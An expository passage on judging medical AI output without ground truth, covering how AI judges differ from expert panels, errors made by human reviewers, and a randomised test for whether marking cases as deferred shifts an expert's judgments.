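When no outcome will show which judgment was right, offices have to rely on reviewers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that AI now writes more medical text than clinicians can keep up with, so developers also use AI models to judge it. When one such model replaced a panel of experts, the preferred text changed in 41.7% of comparisons. Human reviewers also make mistakes. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study in which AI and people extracted quality measures from hospital records, and human errors accounted for nearly half of the disagreements. A second reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the AI would judge such disagreements more fairly.

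An office can test whether marking cases as deferred changes an expert's judgments, even if it doesn't know the right answers. If it marks cases at random, the marked and unmarked groups should contain about the same share of positive cases. If the expert says "yes" to 20% of the unmarked cases and 14% of the marked ones, and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the marking has changed the expert's judgments. The office would need the right answers to tell whether the change was an improvement.
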